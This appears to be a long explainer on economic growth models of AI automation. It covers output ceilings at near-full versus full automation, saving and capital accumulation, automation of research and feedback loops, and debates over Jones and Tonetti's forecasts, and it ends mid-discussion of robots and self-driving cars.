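Capital has to be built up through saving, so how soon the gap opens depends on how fast the economy saves. Suppose that each year people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out, and that the economy starts with one machine per worker. A, L and σ keep their earlier values. The results are illustrations computed from the model, not forecasts.

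With full automation, each unit of capital produces one unit of output a year. The economy reinvests a quarter of that and loses a twentieth of a unit to wear, so capital grows by about 20 percent a year. Adding the savings from what the workers produce, the capital stock after t years is

K = 2.25·e^(0.2t) − 1.25

An economy at 99 percent automation follows exactly this path until it has 99 machines per worker, which takes about 19 years. At 99.9 percent, it follows the path until it has 999 machines per worker, which takes about 30 years. Each time the human share of tasks falls tenfold, the economy needs ten times as much capital before human tasks limit output. At 20 percent growth, accumulating that capital takes about 11.5 more years.

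| Year | Output at β = 99% | At β = 99.9% | At β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 30 | 810 | 910 | 910 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 6,650 | 6,710 |
| 50 | 5,300 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| 60 | 6,600 | 209,000 | 366,000 |
| In the long run | 8,040 | 800,000 | No limit |

The economy with 99 percent automation falls behind gradually. It is about 11 percent smaller than the fully automated economy in year 30, less than half its size in year 40, and 2 percent of its size in year 60. By then it is still 3,000 times as productive as when it started.

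Output eventually settles near 8,040, short of its ceiling of 10,000. With a fixed saving rate, the ratio of capital to output ends up close to s/(g + δ), where s is the saving rate, g is the growth rate of general productivity and δ (delta) is the rate at which capital wears out. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* derives this result for a similar economy. Here s is 0.25, g is zero and δ is 0.05, so the economy ends with five units of capital for each unit of output. All its saving then goes into replacing worn-out machines. Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited capital, but 8,040 units of output a year can maintain only about 40,200 units of capital.

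The timing depends heavily on the assumptions. With a saving rate of 15 percent, capital on the fast path grows at about 10 percent a year, and the 99 percent economy stays on that path for about 37 years. At the original saving rate, an economy that starts with nine machines per worker stays on it for only about 11 years. These figures also assume that β jumps to its final level in year zero and stays there, so continuing automation would change them.

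People might also save less as the return on capital falls. Korinek and Suh allow for this by having households plan ahead, and they find an upper bound on output that holds for a wide range of preferences. Households stop adding capital once its return falls to the rate at which they discount the future plus the rate at which machines wear out. With the paper's parameters and 99 percent automation, the bound is about 1,100 times the output at the start of their simulations. The bound is finite for every β below one and becomes infinite when β equals one.

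More elaborate models show the same delay. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, the human share would fall to zero over 20 years, but from year 14 a planner slows automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches 100 percent of what the economy could have produced, because the fully automated economy keeps compounding. The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* adds a permanent cap on automation to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which larger AI training runs automate more tasks. With no cap, world output grows by more than 10 percent a year indefinitely from 2037. With a 99 percent cap, such growth also begins in 2037 but lasts only until 2100. With a 90 percent cap, it lasts from 2038 to 2072.

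Those dates depend on untested assumptions about AI, but Jones and Tonetti find a similar resemblance in a much slower economy. In one of their simulations, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever. Output per person looks remarkably similar in the two simulations for the next 75 years. During that time, people could hardly tell from data on total output which of the two economies they were living in.

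### A machine that does the last task badly

The argument so far assumes that machines either match people at a task or cannot do it. In practice, a machine may be able to do a task but only with a great deal of capital. Growiec considers machines that are relatively worse at one of his two sub-tasks and finds a middle phase in which machines could do everything, but firms leave that sub-task to people until machines are plentiful enough.

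Suppose machines can do every task but need 100 times as much capital for the last 1 percent as for the others. At σ = 0.5, firms don't use machines for those last tasks until there are about 990 machines per worker. Between 99 and about 990 machines per worker, this fully automatable economy produces exactly as much as one in which only 99 percent of tasks can be automated.

After that, the two diverge sharply. Machines that do the last tasks at a hundredth of normal efficiency lower output per unit of capital by only 16 percent in the long run, because those tasks are such a small part of the total. With the saving rate and depreciation used above, capital still grows by about 16 percent a year instead of 20, and output has no ceiling, whereas without those machines it would stay bounded.

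High costs may only delay a task's automation. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make using them profitable. A permanent gap between 99 and 100 percent automation would require some other barrier, such as customers who want a person to do a task or a law that reserves it for people.

### In what sense is 100 percent a knife-edge?

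Output has a finite ceiling for every β below one and no ceiling when β equals one. This discontinuity arises only with unlimited capital. With any given amount of capital, output changes smoothly as β rises and stops changing once β reaches the threshold, which is below one.

Mathematically, the answer depends on the order in which two limits are taken. Divide output at some β by output with full automation. If capital stays fixed while β rises to one, the ratio reaches one. If β stays fixed below one while capital grows without limit, the ratio falls to zero. An economy in which both are rising can end up anywhere in between, depending on how the capital stock compares with the ceiling. At σ = 0.5 and A = 1, once machines are very plentiful, the ratio is close to

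1/(1 + K/C)

where C is the output ceiling at the current β. If capital is a hundredth of the ceiling, the economy is about 1 percent below full automation. If capital equals the ceiling, it produces about half as much. The gap stays small as long as automation raises the ceiling faster than saving adds machines, even if some human tasks always remain.

Removing the ceiling on output doesn't guarantee endless growth either. Saving has to more than replace the machines that wear out, so in a fully automated economy the saving rate times A must exceed δ. With the saving and depreciation rates used here, A must be above 0.2. If it is lower, the economy stops growing even when every task is automated.

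Natural resources can stop growth as well. Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives a constant share of income. The threshold stays where it was, but each new machine now adds less output than the one before, even with full automation. If that share is 10 percent, the supply is one unit, and the saving and depreciation rates are 25 and 5 percent as before, the fully automated economy settles at an output of about 1.95 million and the 99 percent economy at about 2,300. Automating the last 1 percent therefore multiplies output by a finite factor, roughly 860.

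Without a fixed factor, the gap between near-full and full automation depends on whether the date or the automated share, β, is chosen first. In the saving example, for any date, some β below 100 percent gives exactly the fully automated output up to that date. A β of 99.9 percent is enough for 30 years, and 99.9998 percent for 60. But no single β below 100 percent is enough for all dates.

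## Does growth speed up only when the last task is automated?

Growth can speed up before the last task is automated. While machines are still taking over tasks, growth depends mainly on how quickly they do so, and an economy can grow as fast as a fully automated one while always leaving some tasks to people. Fast growth has to wait for the last task only if automation stops short of completion. An economy that stays 99 percent automated eventually stops growing, while a fully automated one can keep growing.

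### Growth after automation stops

Suppose automation stops permanently at some β below one. Output approaches its ceiling and can then grow only as fast as the ceiling rises. With a constant workforce, the ceiling rises at the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. In the earlier saving example, people never get better, so growth fades to zero. At 99 percent automation, output grows by an average of 21 percent a year between years 20 and 30, 14 percent a year over the next decade, and about 2 percent a year between years 50 and 60.

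Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion for an economy in which people keep 5 percent of tasks forever, and their historical estimates suggest that the final growth rate could be very low. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, people getting better at given tasks and general productivity gains together contributed no more than −0.1 percent a year, excluding the benefits of more schooling. They doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, would invert matrices much better than a graduate in 1950.

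They also estimate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At σ = 0.3, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate depends on a language model's classification of tasks. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and the estimated loss largely disappears.

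Growth is very different once machines can do every task. When capital is plentiful, output is then close to A·K. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

s·A − δ

This is AK growth, which continues without new inventions. In the earlier saving example, output grows by 20 percent a year. If A also grows by 1 percent a year, output growth starts at 21 percent and reaches about 46 percent after 70 years. Aghion and colleagues call this second case a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is still finite on any date.

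The actual growth rate would depend on what it costs to build machines that replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing hardware to match one human brain cost about $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the brain. They calculate that at that price, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, such growth would require saving all of output. They also leave out the cost of robots and treat hardware wear as negligible. If about 30 percent of the hardware wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent. Falling hardware prices would lower it.

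Natural resources would lower the rate too. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land receives a constant 5 percent of income and machines can do all the work. Output then grows 20 times as fast as general productivity, so productivity growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of 20 percent.

Long-run growth therefore jumps at β = 1. With σ below one and no improvement in human tasks, it is zero at 99.9999 percent automation and perhaps 20 percent at 100 percent. But this compares two economies in which automation has already ended, so it doesn't show how fast either grew while tasks were still being automated.

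### Growth while automation continues

Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share h shrinks steadily but never reaches zero. When freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the output ceiling is

A·L·h^(−1/(1−σ))

If A and L are constant, the ceiling grows at 1/(1−σ) times the rate at which h shrinks. Since h shrinks at rate x, the ceiling grows at the rate

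x/(1−σ)

Output also grows at this rate, as long as saving adds machines fast enough. If people get better at their tasks too, output grows faster.

Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7 percent a year for US private business since 1950. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives growth of 0.017/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. They find that labour-augmenting productivity, which measures each worker's effective contribution, grew by 2.3 percent a year, so automation at this pace could account for all of that growth.

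Growth in this economy doesn't change when automation is nearly complete. If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and x stays at 1.7 percent, they would do 1 percent around 2196 and 0.1 percent about 135 years later. Growth would be 2.4 percent on both dates. Machines took over about 1.1 percent of all tasks in 1950, but would take over only 0.017 percent around 2196. Automating this smaller share would add as much to growth because each remaining task holds back output more and the freed workers are spread over fewer tasks.

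Growth rises when the automation rate x rises, however many tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti estimate an automation rate of 4.2 percent a year for the computer industry. If the whole economy automated at that rate, starting with people still doing 19 percent of tasks, the formula would give growth of 6 percent a year at σ = 0.3. (The computer industry itself grew faster than this, mostly for reasons other than automating new tasks.) In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, 30 years of automation alternate with 30 years in which machines take over no new tasks. Growth is high during the years of automation and low during the pauses, although the economy never finishes automating.

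The full effect takes time because part of it comes from building more machines. With capital's share of income at 42 percent and task shares at their 2023 values, doubling x from 1.7 to 3.4 percent would raise growth by about 1.2 percentage points immediately. Growth would rise by roughly another 1.2 points over the next few decades as capital accumulated.

This calculation assumes that machines are already much cheaper than people at the tasks they take over, and that firms were only waiting for the technology. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, machines gradually improve at a task, and a firm switches when a machine and a person cost the same. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, whereas the person would have improved very little. In this model, a higher x speeds up growth only if machines also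 keep getting better at the tasks they have taken over.

### How fast can automation raise growth?

Growth of x/(1−σ) can't rise forever with x, because the economy has to build the machines. Once the ceiling rises faster than capital can grow, capital sets the pace. In the long run, with A constant, output grows at whichever is smaller:

x/(1−σ) or s·A − δ

The second rate is AK growth, the same as under full automation. The economy can reach it in the long run even though people always have some tasks left. With the earlier values, this rate is 20 percent. At σ = 0.5, the economy reaches it if machines take over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, they need to take over 14 percent each year.

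Korinek and Suh derive the same limits for households that plan their saving. With their parameters, AK growth is 18 percent a year and σ is 0.5. Output growth therefore rises with x until x reaches 9 percent a year, and increasing x further does not raise long-run growth.

Even a growth explosion doesn't strictly require automating every task. If A rises, the limit set by capital rises with it, and growth can increase without bound as long as x rises fast enough to match. The human share would shrink ever faster without reaching zero. This is mathematically possible, but it requires an endless supply of harder and harder tasks that machines master at an accelerating pace.

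### Why the spread of task difficulty matters

Whether x stays constant depends on how difficult the remaining tasks are for machines. Korinek and Suh measure a task's difficulty by how much computation a machine needs to do it. They assume that the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do rises exponentially, in line with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in performance about every two years. The same technical progress can then produce very different paths of automation, depending on how difficult the remaining tasks are.

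In the first case, difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of ever harder tasks. Each doubling of machine capability automates the same fraction of the tasks that remain, so x is constant. If capability doubles every two years and x is 1 percent, each doubling automates about 2 percent of the remaining tasks.

In the second case, difficulty has a maximum, on the grounds that the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. Tasks are spread evenly over the doublings needed to reach that maximum. Each doubling therefore automates the same number of tasks, and the human share falls in a straight line to zero. If it reaches zero in year T, then in year t the automation rate is

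x = 1/(T − t)

The rate x rises because machines take over the same number of tasks each year from a shrinking remainder. It is 5 percent a year with 20 years to go, 10 percent with 10 years to go, and 100 percent with one year to go. The ceiling's growth rate, 1/((1−σ)(T − t)), rises in the same way.

The table compares this path with one on which x stays at 5 percent. On both paths, σ is 0.5 and people start out doing 39 percent of tasks. The growth rates shown are those at the start.

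| Year | Human share, straight line to zero | Growth of the ceiling | Human share, constant x | Growth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 29% | 13% | 31% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| 15 | 10% | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| 19 | 2% | 200% | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 0% | No ceiling | 14% | 10% |

After five years, the human shares differ by about one percentage point, which would be hard to detect because economists can measure automation only roughly. A steady record so far is therefore weak evidence that x will stay constant. To tell the paths apart early, researchers would need to know how hard the remaining tasks are to automate, which they can't learn from past automation rates.

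The ceiling's growth rate also overstates how fast output can rise near the end. From about year nine, with AK growth of 18 percent, the ceiling on the straight-line path rises faster than capital can keep growing. After that, output depends increasingly on the supply of machines, and the last few tasks are automated when the economy is already short of machines for the earlier ones.

### Korinek and Suh's simulations

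Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios that differ only in how difficult the tasks are. In each, machines start out doing 61 percent of tasks, A is 0.5, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and households discount the future by 4 percent a year. General productivity doesn't grow, so growth comes only from automation and the capital that people build in response.

| Scenario | How the human share falls | Output growth |
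|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | By 1 percent a year, without reaching zero | About 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | In a straight line to zero over 20 years | Rises to 18 percent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | In a straight line to zero over 5 years | Rises to 18 percent a year, but sooner |
| Burst of automation | Quickly at first, then along a long tail | Fast at first, then slower |

The business-as-usual result is 2 percent, because the formula divides 1 percent by 0.5. The 20-year and 5-year dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who forecast in May 2023 that AGI would arrive within 5 to 20 years.

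In the 5-year scenario, growth takes off before automation is complete. After about three years, the economy crosses the threshold beyond which further automation adds nothing until there are more machines. At that point, people still do about 16 percent of tasks on the straight-line automation path.

In the burst scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, perhaps most office work, while a long tail of tasks stays with people for technical, legal or cultural reasons. Human tasks start to limit output again around year nine. Once only the tail is left, the human share falls by 1 percent a year, so the formula implies that growth eventually slows to 2 percent.

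The burst still makes the economy permanently larger. If it automates nine tenths of the tasks that people would otherwise still be doing, the ceiling ends up 100 times as high as it would have been. After that, the ceiling rises no faster than under business as usual. A period of very rapid growth is therefore poor evidence that an economy is approaching full automation.

The 18 percent figure depends heavily on the saving rate. In the long run, households in Korinek and Suh's model save 56 percent of output, because they are patient and capital continues to earn a high return. With A at 0.5 and a tenth of the capital wearing out each year, growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 percent a year. If households saved 25 percent instead, the fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year, barely faster than business as usual.

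Trammell and Korinek argue that lower saving can't hold growth back forever if A keeps rising, because the return on capital also rises and makes saving more rewarding. But A is constant in these simulations. They show well how the timing of growth depends on task difficulty, but the growth rate after full automation depends mostly on the assumptions about saving and machine productivity.

### Fast growth while people still do most of the work

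Jones writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold output back, and that this delays the large gains. But growth rises much earlier in a set of scenarios he developed with Korinek and other economists, which model the US economy up to 2030 with σ at 0.5. In their extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the work that people did in 2024, measured by pay, and GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year.

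The scenarios differ greatly in how fast automation proceeds. The table's third column is calculated from the paper's adoption curves and leaves out any new tasks that people gain.

| Scenario | Share of 2024 human work that AI performs in 2030 | Share of remaining human work automated in the year to 2030 | GDP growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 4% | 5.4% |
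| Extreme | 30% | 14% | 15.4% |

GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. Even in the extreme scenario, people still do about 70 percent of their 2024 work without AI. Growth is high in that scenario because the automated part nearly doubles in one year and AI more than doubles productivity on the work it performs.

These scenarios aren't forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The extreme one also needs about 56 percent more capital by 2030 than the economy would have had without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds more strongly than historical saving rates would suggest, because computing hardware attracts investors from around the world and takes only a year or two to build. If firms couldn't build data centres that fast, growth would be lower.

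Such growth might not last either. In this model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ about 62 percent of workers. Once AI had taken over most of the tasks in these occupations, x would fall, and so would growth, unless robots began to automate physical work.

Jones's statement and the extreme scenario are compatible because they assume very different rates of automation. If x stays near its historical level, large gains take many decades and arrive only after machines have taken over most of the remaining tasks. If x jumps to 14 percent, growth is fast right away. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which also include automation's effect on research, growth accelerates for at least 50 years while people still do some tasks. When automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In these simulations, only the explosion, in which income becomes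 infinite at a finite date, requires automating the last weak links.

### When a one-time rise looks like a growth explosion

Even if automation stops for good, the rise in output it has already caused can look explosive if it happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous maximum. Their 100-fold rise, which assumes σ = 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, would mean annual growth of 58 percent if spread evenly over ten years, 9.6 percent over 50 years, and 4.7 percent over a century.

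The formula for steady automation gives the same numbers. For the human share to fall to a tenth in ten years, x has to be about 23 percent a year. Dividing by 0.5 gives a continuous growth rate of 46 percent, which compounds to 58 percent over a year. A temporary rise in output and steady growth from automation are the same process, and differ only in whether machines keep taking over tasks.

The table shows the annual growth that several such rises would produce, and the longest each could take, if spread evenly, and still average 30 percent a year. The smaller rises correspond to earlier examples with a lower σ, less automation or no movement of workers.

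| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Longest time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 58% | 9.6% | 4.7% | 17.6 years |
| 16-fold | 32% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 10.6 years |
| 10-fold | 26% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 8.8 years |
| 2.7-fold | 10% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.8 years |
| 1.19-fold | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | Never for a full year |

The last row shows Jones and Tonetti's case in which machines do all cognitive work without limit at σ = 0.3. Even if the whole gain arrived in one year, growth would be 19 percent, which is below the threshold. A 100-fold rise would put annual growth well above the threshold if it took a decade, but far below it if it took a century, when growth would be about twice the usual rate in rich countries.

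New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth that follows this pattern peaks at a higher rate than the same growth spread evenly over the same period. When output rises 100-fold along an S-curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of output), growth briefly reaches 30 percent a year if the middle 90 percent of the rise takes about 26 years or less.

These calculations take the rise in output as given and consider only how long it takes, but firms also have to build the machines that make it possible. If capital and output can't grow faster than the 18 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's simulations, a 100-fold rise takes at least 26 years and growth never reaches Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. For a one-time rise to look explosive, AI has to automate most tasks within a couple of decades, and firms have to be able to build the machines just as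 fast.

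## What changes when research is automated too?

In the models so far, machines take over tasks at a pace the economist chooses in advance. In practice, that pace depends on research, and machines can do some of that research. This creates a feedback loop. New ideas make machines more productive, firms use the better machines for more tasks, and output rises. A richer economy then spends more on research, which produces more ideas. Whether this loop leads to a growth explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long some tasks still need people.

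### While some research tasks still need people

Aghion and colleagues apply the task model to research itself. Machines already help with typing papers, analysing data and sequencing genomes, and AI may extend the list. In their simplest version, people use ideas to make all goods, so output is A·L, where A now stands for the stock of ideas. The number of new ideas per year is

A^φ·R

R is research output, which combines research tasks with σ below one, as the whole economy does with its tasks. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is one, a constant amount of research keeps A growing at a constant rate. If φ is below one, steady growth requires more and more research. If φ is negative, each new idea makes the next one harder to find.

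Suppose machines take over half of the remaining research tasks and automation then stops. If σ is 0.5, machines are plentiful, and researchers can move between tasks, research output quadruples. New ideas arrive four times as fast at first, but when φ is below one, the easier ideas run out and growth gradually returns to its old rate. At φ = −2, the stock of ideas ends up 59 percent larger than it would have been without the automation, a level effect like that of a single burst of automation in ordinary production.

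Growth stays higher only if machines keep taking over research tasks. If they take over a fraction x of the remaining ones each year, and the number of researchers grows at rate n, ideas grow in the long run at the rate

(x/(1−σ) + n)/(1−φ)

With x at 1.7 percent, σ at 0.3, n at 1 percent and φ at −2, ideas grow by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent without automation. People always keep some of the research tasks, as they do in ordinary production.

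Past inventions have automated research tasks too. In the journal version of his essay, quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones notes that better scientific instruments made researchers more productive, yet US growth per person stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. If φ is well below one, growth would have slowed without those inventions, and Jones acknowledges in his slides that they may have kept it at 2 percent. The record is therefore weaker evidence against fast growth than it may seem, because it fits a model in which automating research matters a great deal but has so far only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

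### When no research tasks need people

If machines do all the research, the economy finds A^φ·K new ideas a year, where K is the capital stock. Aghion and colleagues show that when φ is above zero, income then becomes infinite at a finite date, which they call a Type II growth explosion. In the Type I explosion described earlier, growth also rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

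In a simplified version with A in place of K, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^φ. If that rate starts at g, ideas become infinite after 1/(φ·g) years. With g at 2 percent and φ at 0.5, that takes 100 years. Growth is only 4 percent after 50 years, but 20 percent after 90 years and 200 percent after 99.

The condition that φ is above zero is hard to meet. If φ is zero, growth settles at a constant rate, and if φ is negative, growth fades even though machines do all the research. This is because people still make the goods in this example, including the machines that do the research. Once machines make the goods as well, output is proportional to A·K, and capital can build more capital. Income then becomes infinite at a finite date whatever φ is, provided that saving more than replaces the machines that wear out. If ideas are as hard to find as most estimates suggest, automating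 research alone would not cause an explosion in this model, but automating research and production together would.

Aghion and colleagues also show that an explosion doesn't need full automation if σ is exactly one. Let a be the automated share of production tasks and b the automated share of research tasks. In a slightly simplified form, their condition is

b/((1 − a)(1 − φ)) > 1

If σ were one and φ were −2, automating just over three quarters of both production and research tasks would be enough to cause an explosion in growth. By Jones and Tonetti's count, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 72 percent in 2000 to 81 percent in 2023, with no sign of an explosion. An explosion can take decades to become visible, and the count doesn't cover research separately, but this is another reason to doubt that σ is as high as one. When σ is below one, any fixed set of human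 research tasks eventually limits the supply of ideas.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole loop

Jones and Tonetti build a model in which the pace of automation comes out of the loop itself. The stock of ideas, Q, grows each year by

q·R^λ·Q^φ

where q is a constant. R is research spending, a fixed share of total output. The exponent λ (lambda) would be below one if researchers working at the same time duplicated each other's work, but Jones and Tonetti set it to one. They set φ to −2, based on earlier estimates of how much harder ideas are getting to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending then has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

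Research in this model uses ordinary output, so automating a task in production also automates it in research. This assumption keeps the model simple, but it rules out a period in which AI has automated most of research and little else.

Ideas raise the productivity of machines much more than that of people. In the version based on the whole of US private business, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.1 percent more productive at every task they can do, and people 0.5 percent. A function f(i) ranks tasks from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where they have the least. For the hardest tasks, it is close to

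f(i) = (1 − i)^3.46

where i is again the task's position on the line. Firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a person. With an exponent of 3.46, halving the number of human tasks therefore requires the combined effect of better machines and higher wages to grow about elevenfold.

The same exponent links growth to the automation rate. At the start, machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, and wages rise about 2 percent a year relative to the cost of machines. Adding these two rates and dividing by 3.46 gives an automation rate of 1.6 percent a year, close to the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti estimate from history. If growth speeds up, wages rise faster, and more tasks become worth automating each year.

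### Three endings

The historical data show roughly how f(i) behaves for the tasks machines have already taken over, but not for the last few, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| Ending | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People keep 3% of tasks forever | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year |
| The human share shrinks towards zero without a final date | Stays at about 36–37% | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
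| Machines take over every task by a finite date | Rises to 100% | Income becomes infinite at a finite date |

In the first ending, capital's share falls to zero because machine work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to the tasks people still do. In the middle ending, machine work also keeps getting cheaper, but machines take over new tasks just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth can still accelerate in this case because it depends on the automation rate, which rises over time.

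When the model follows broad historical trends, income per person is almost the same in all three endings for about 75 years, because the endings differ mainly in what happens to the last 3 percent of tasks. If the human share started at 19 percent in 2023 and fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would reach 3 percent in about 108 years. The accelerating automation in the simulations would shorten this somewhat.

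### How strong is the feedback?

To find out what happens in the middle ending, Jones and Tonetti derive an index of increasing returns, which they write as Φ (capital phi). It measures how much output per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1 percent:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θₗ + s/(1 − s)·θₖ)

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, and θₖ and θₗ are the percentages by which 1 percent more ideas raises the productivity of machines and people. The first factor is one third, so 1 percent more research spending eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas. The second factor includes the extra machines that people build when output rises. It is about 2.85 in the version based on private business, which makes the product 0.95.

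At 0.95, the loop loses a little strength each time round. A 1 percent rise in output leads to a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, then 0.86 percent, and the total approaches 20 percent. Growth in output per person therefore settles at a constant rate, given by

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, that rate is 19 percent a year. It is enormous by historical standards, but the economy takes far more than a century to approach it. The formula is also very sensitive. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent a year and a Φ of 0.98 would give 49 percent, while a constant population would give no long-run growth at all.

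When Φ is above one, each round adds more than the last and growth explodes, even with a constant population. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 when they assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the US computer industry, which they estimate have improved relative to people by 9.5 percent a year. The share of tasks done by people reaches zero only at the moment income becomes infinite, so no period of full automation has to come first.

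A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one to settle whether the slower economy would eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti report a long-run capital share of 36 percent, but their formula for it, 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ is the exponent 3.46, gives 41 percent at σ = 0.3. That would raise Φ to about 1.13. The formula gives 36 percent when σ is 0.2. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the main simulation also had increasing returns strong enough for an explosion, but its prediction for the next few decades was much the same as in later versions, because a Φ slightly above one takes a very long time to matter.

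### The two simulations

If automation continues broadly as it has in the past, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent. The gain was 19 percent in the January version and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May 2026. An extra 13 percent over 40 years adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

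The simulation based on the computer industry changes much faster. The table compares the March paper with the May slides.

| Computer-industry simulation | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2040, relative to 2% growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Income in 2050, relative to 2% growth | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

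In the March paper, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. With the same Φ and the same initial growth, income in a simple equation would become infinite in 23 years, but in the simulation it takes about 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slower pace to the tasks that people still do for most of that time.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the actual US trend. It assumes that every machine, including tractors and hospital equipment, had already been improving as fast as computers. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to combine them. The simulations differ almost entirely because of one number, the speed at which machines improve relative to people, and critics mostly argue that AI will change that speed.

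### Will inventors aim at the bottlenecks?

Dominic Coey argued in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026) that the model leaves out how AI differs from earlier machines. One of his complaints is that inventors in the model can't aim at the tasks that hold back output.

Directed research already existed between 1950 and 2023, however, so the historical automation rate includes its effects. Coey's objection changes the forecast only if the incentive or the ability to target bottlenecks grows, and the model gives a reason to expect the incentive to grow. In 2023, labour received 58 percent of income for 19 percent of the tasks. If labour receives 64 percent when people do only 1 percent of tasks, spending per human task will be about 20 times as large a share of the economy as in 2023. The reward for automating one more task would rise accordingly, but Jones and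 Tonetti's model does not let inventors respond to it. On the other hand, the remaining tasks may be those that decades of well-paid effort have failed to automate.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows through investment and can work alongside people on any task. In the model, a digital worker is a machine, and it relieves a bottleneck only if it can do a task that machines previously couldn't, which amounts to a higher f(i) for the hardest tasks. If digital workers can do every task, the outcome is the same as with full automation, but if they can do only computer work, physical tasks still limit output. The disagreement is therefore about the shape of f(i), which the historical data don't show for the last tasks.

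Coey also suggests that AI could make research itself more efficient, and the effect of this is clearer. If AI helps scientists find and recombine earlier work, φ would rise. Moving it from −2 to −1.8 would push Φ above one in the slower simulation, and moving it to −1 would raise Φ to about 1.4. A Φ above one would change the long-run outcome but not the next few decades. With growth starting at 2 percent, Jones and Tonetti's simple equation would still put the explosion more than a century away. Fast growth by 2040 would require a jump in the automation rate.

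### Will robots arrive by 2030?

In July 2026, Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author heard Jones speak at a conference, predicted such a jump. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, mainly because robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person should arrive around the end of this decade. Machines would then outperform people at every task that growth depends on, including most of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might stay human for decades. The elasticity σ would no longer matter much for human labour, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy.

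The post quotes σ as 0.2, which suggests that Jones and Tonetti have lowered it from 0.3 since March. It also points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends the historical automation rate. But the post's own forecast requires a far higher rate. For the human share to fall from about 18 percent in 2026 to 1 percent in 2030, machines would have to take over the remaining human tasks at a continuous rate of roughly 70 percent a year, compared with 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

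The evidence for the break is that the length of computer tasks AI can complete has grown quickly and steadily. The post extends this trend to physical work, partly because robots have recently become better at handling objects. Jones's slides mention a less encouraging case, self-driving cars. They first completed a long desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later, although driving is a single, well-studied physical task.

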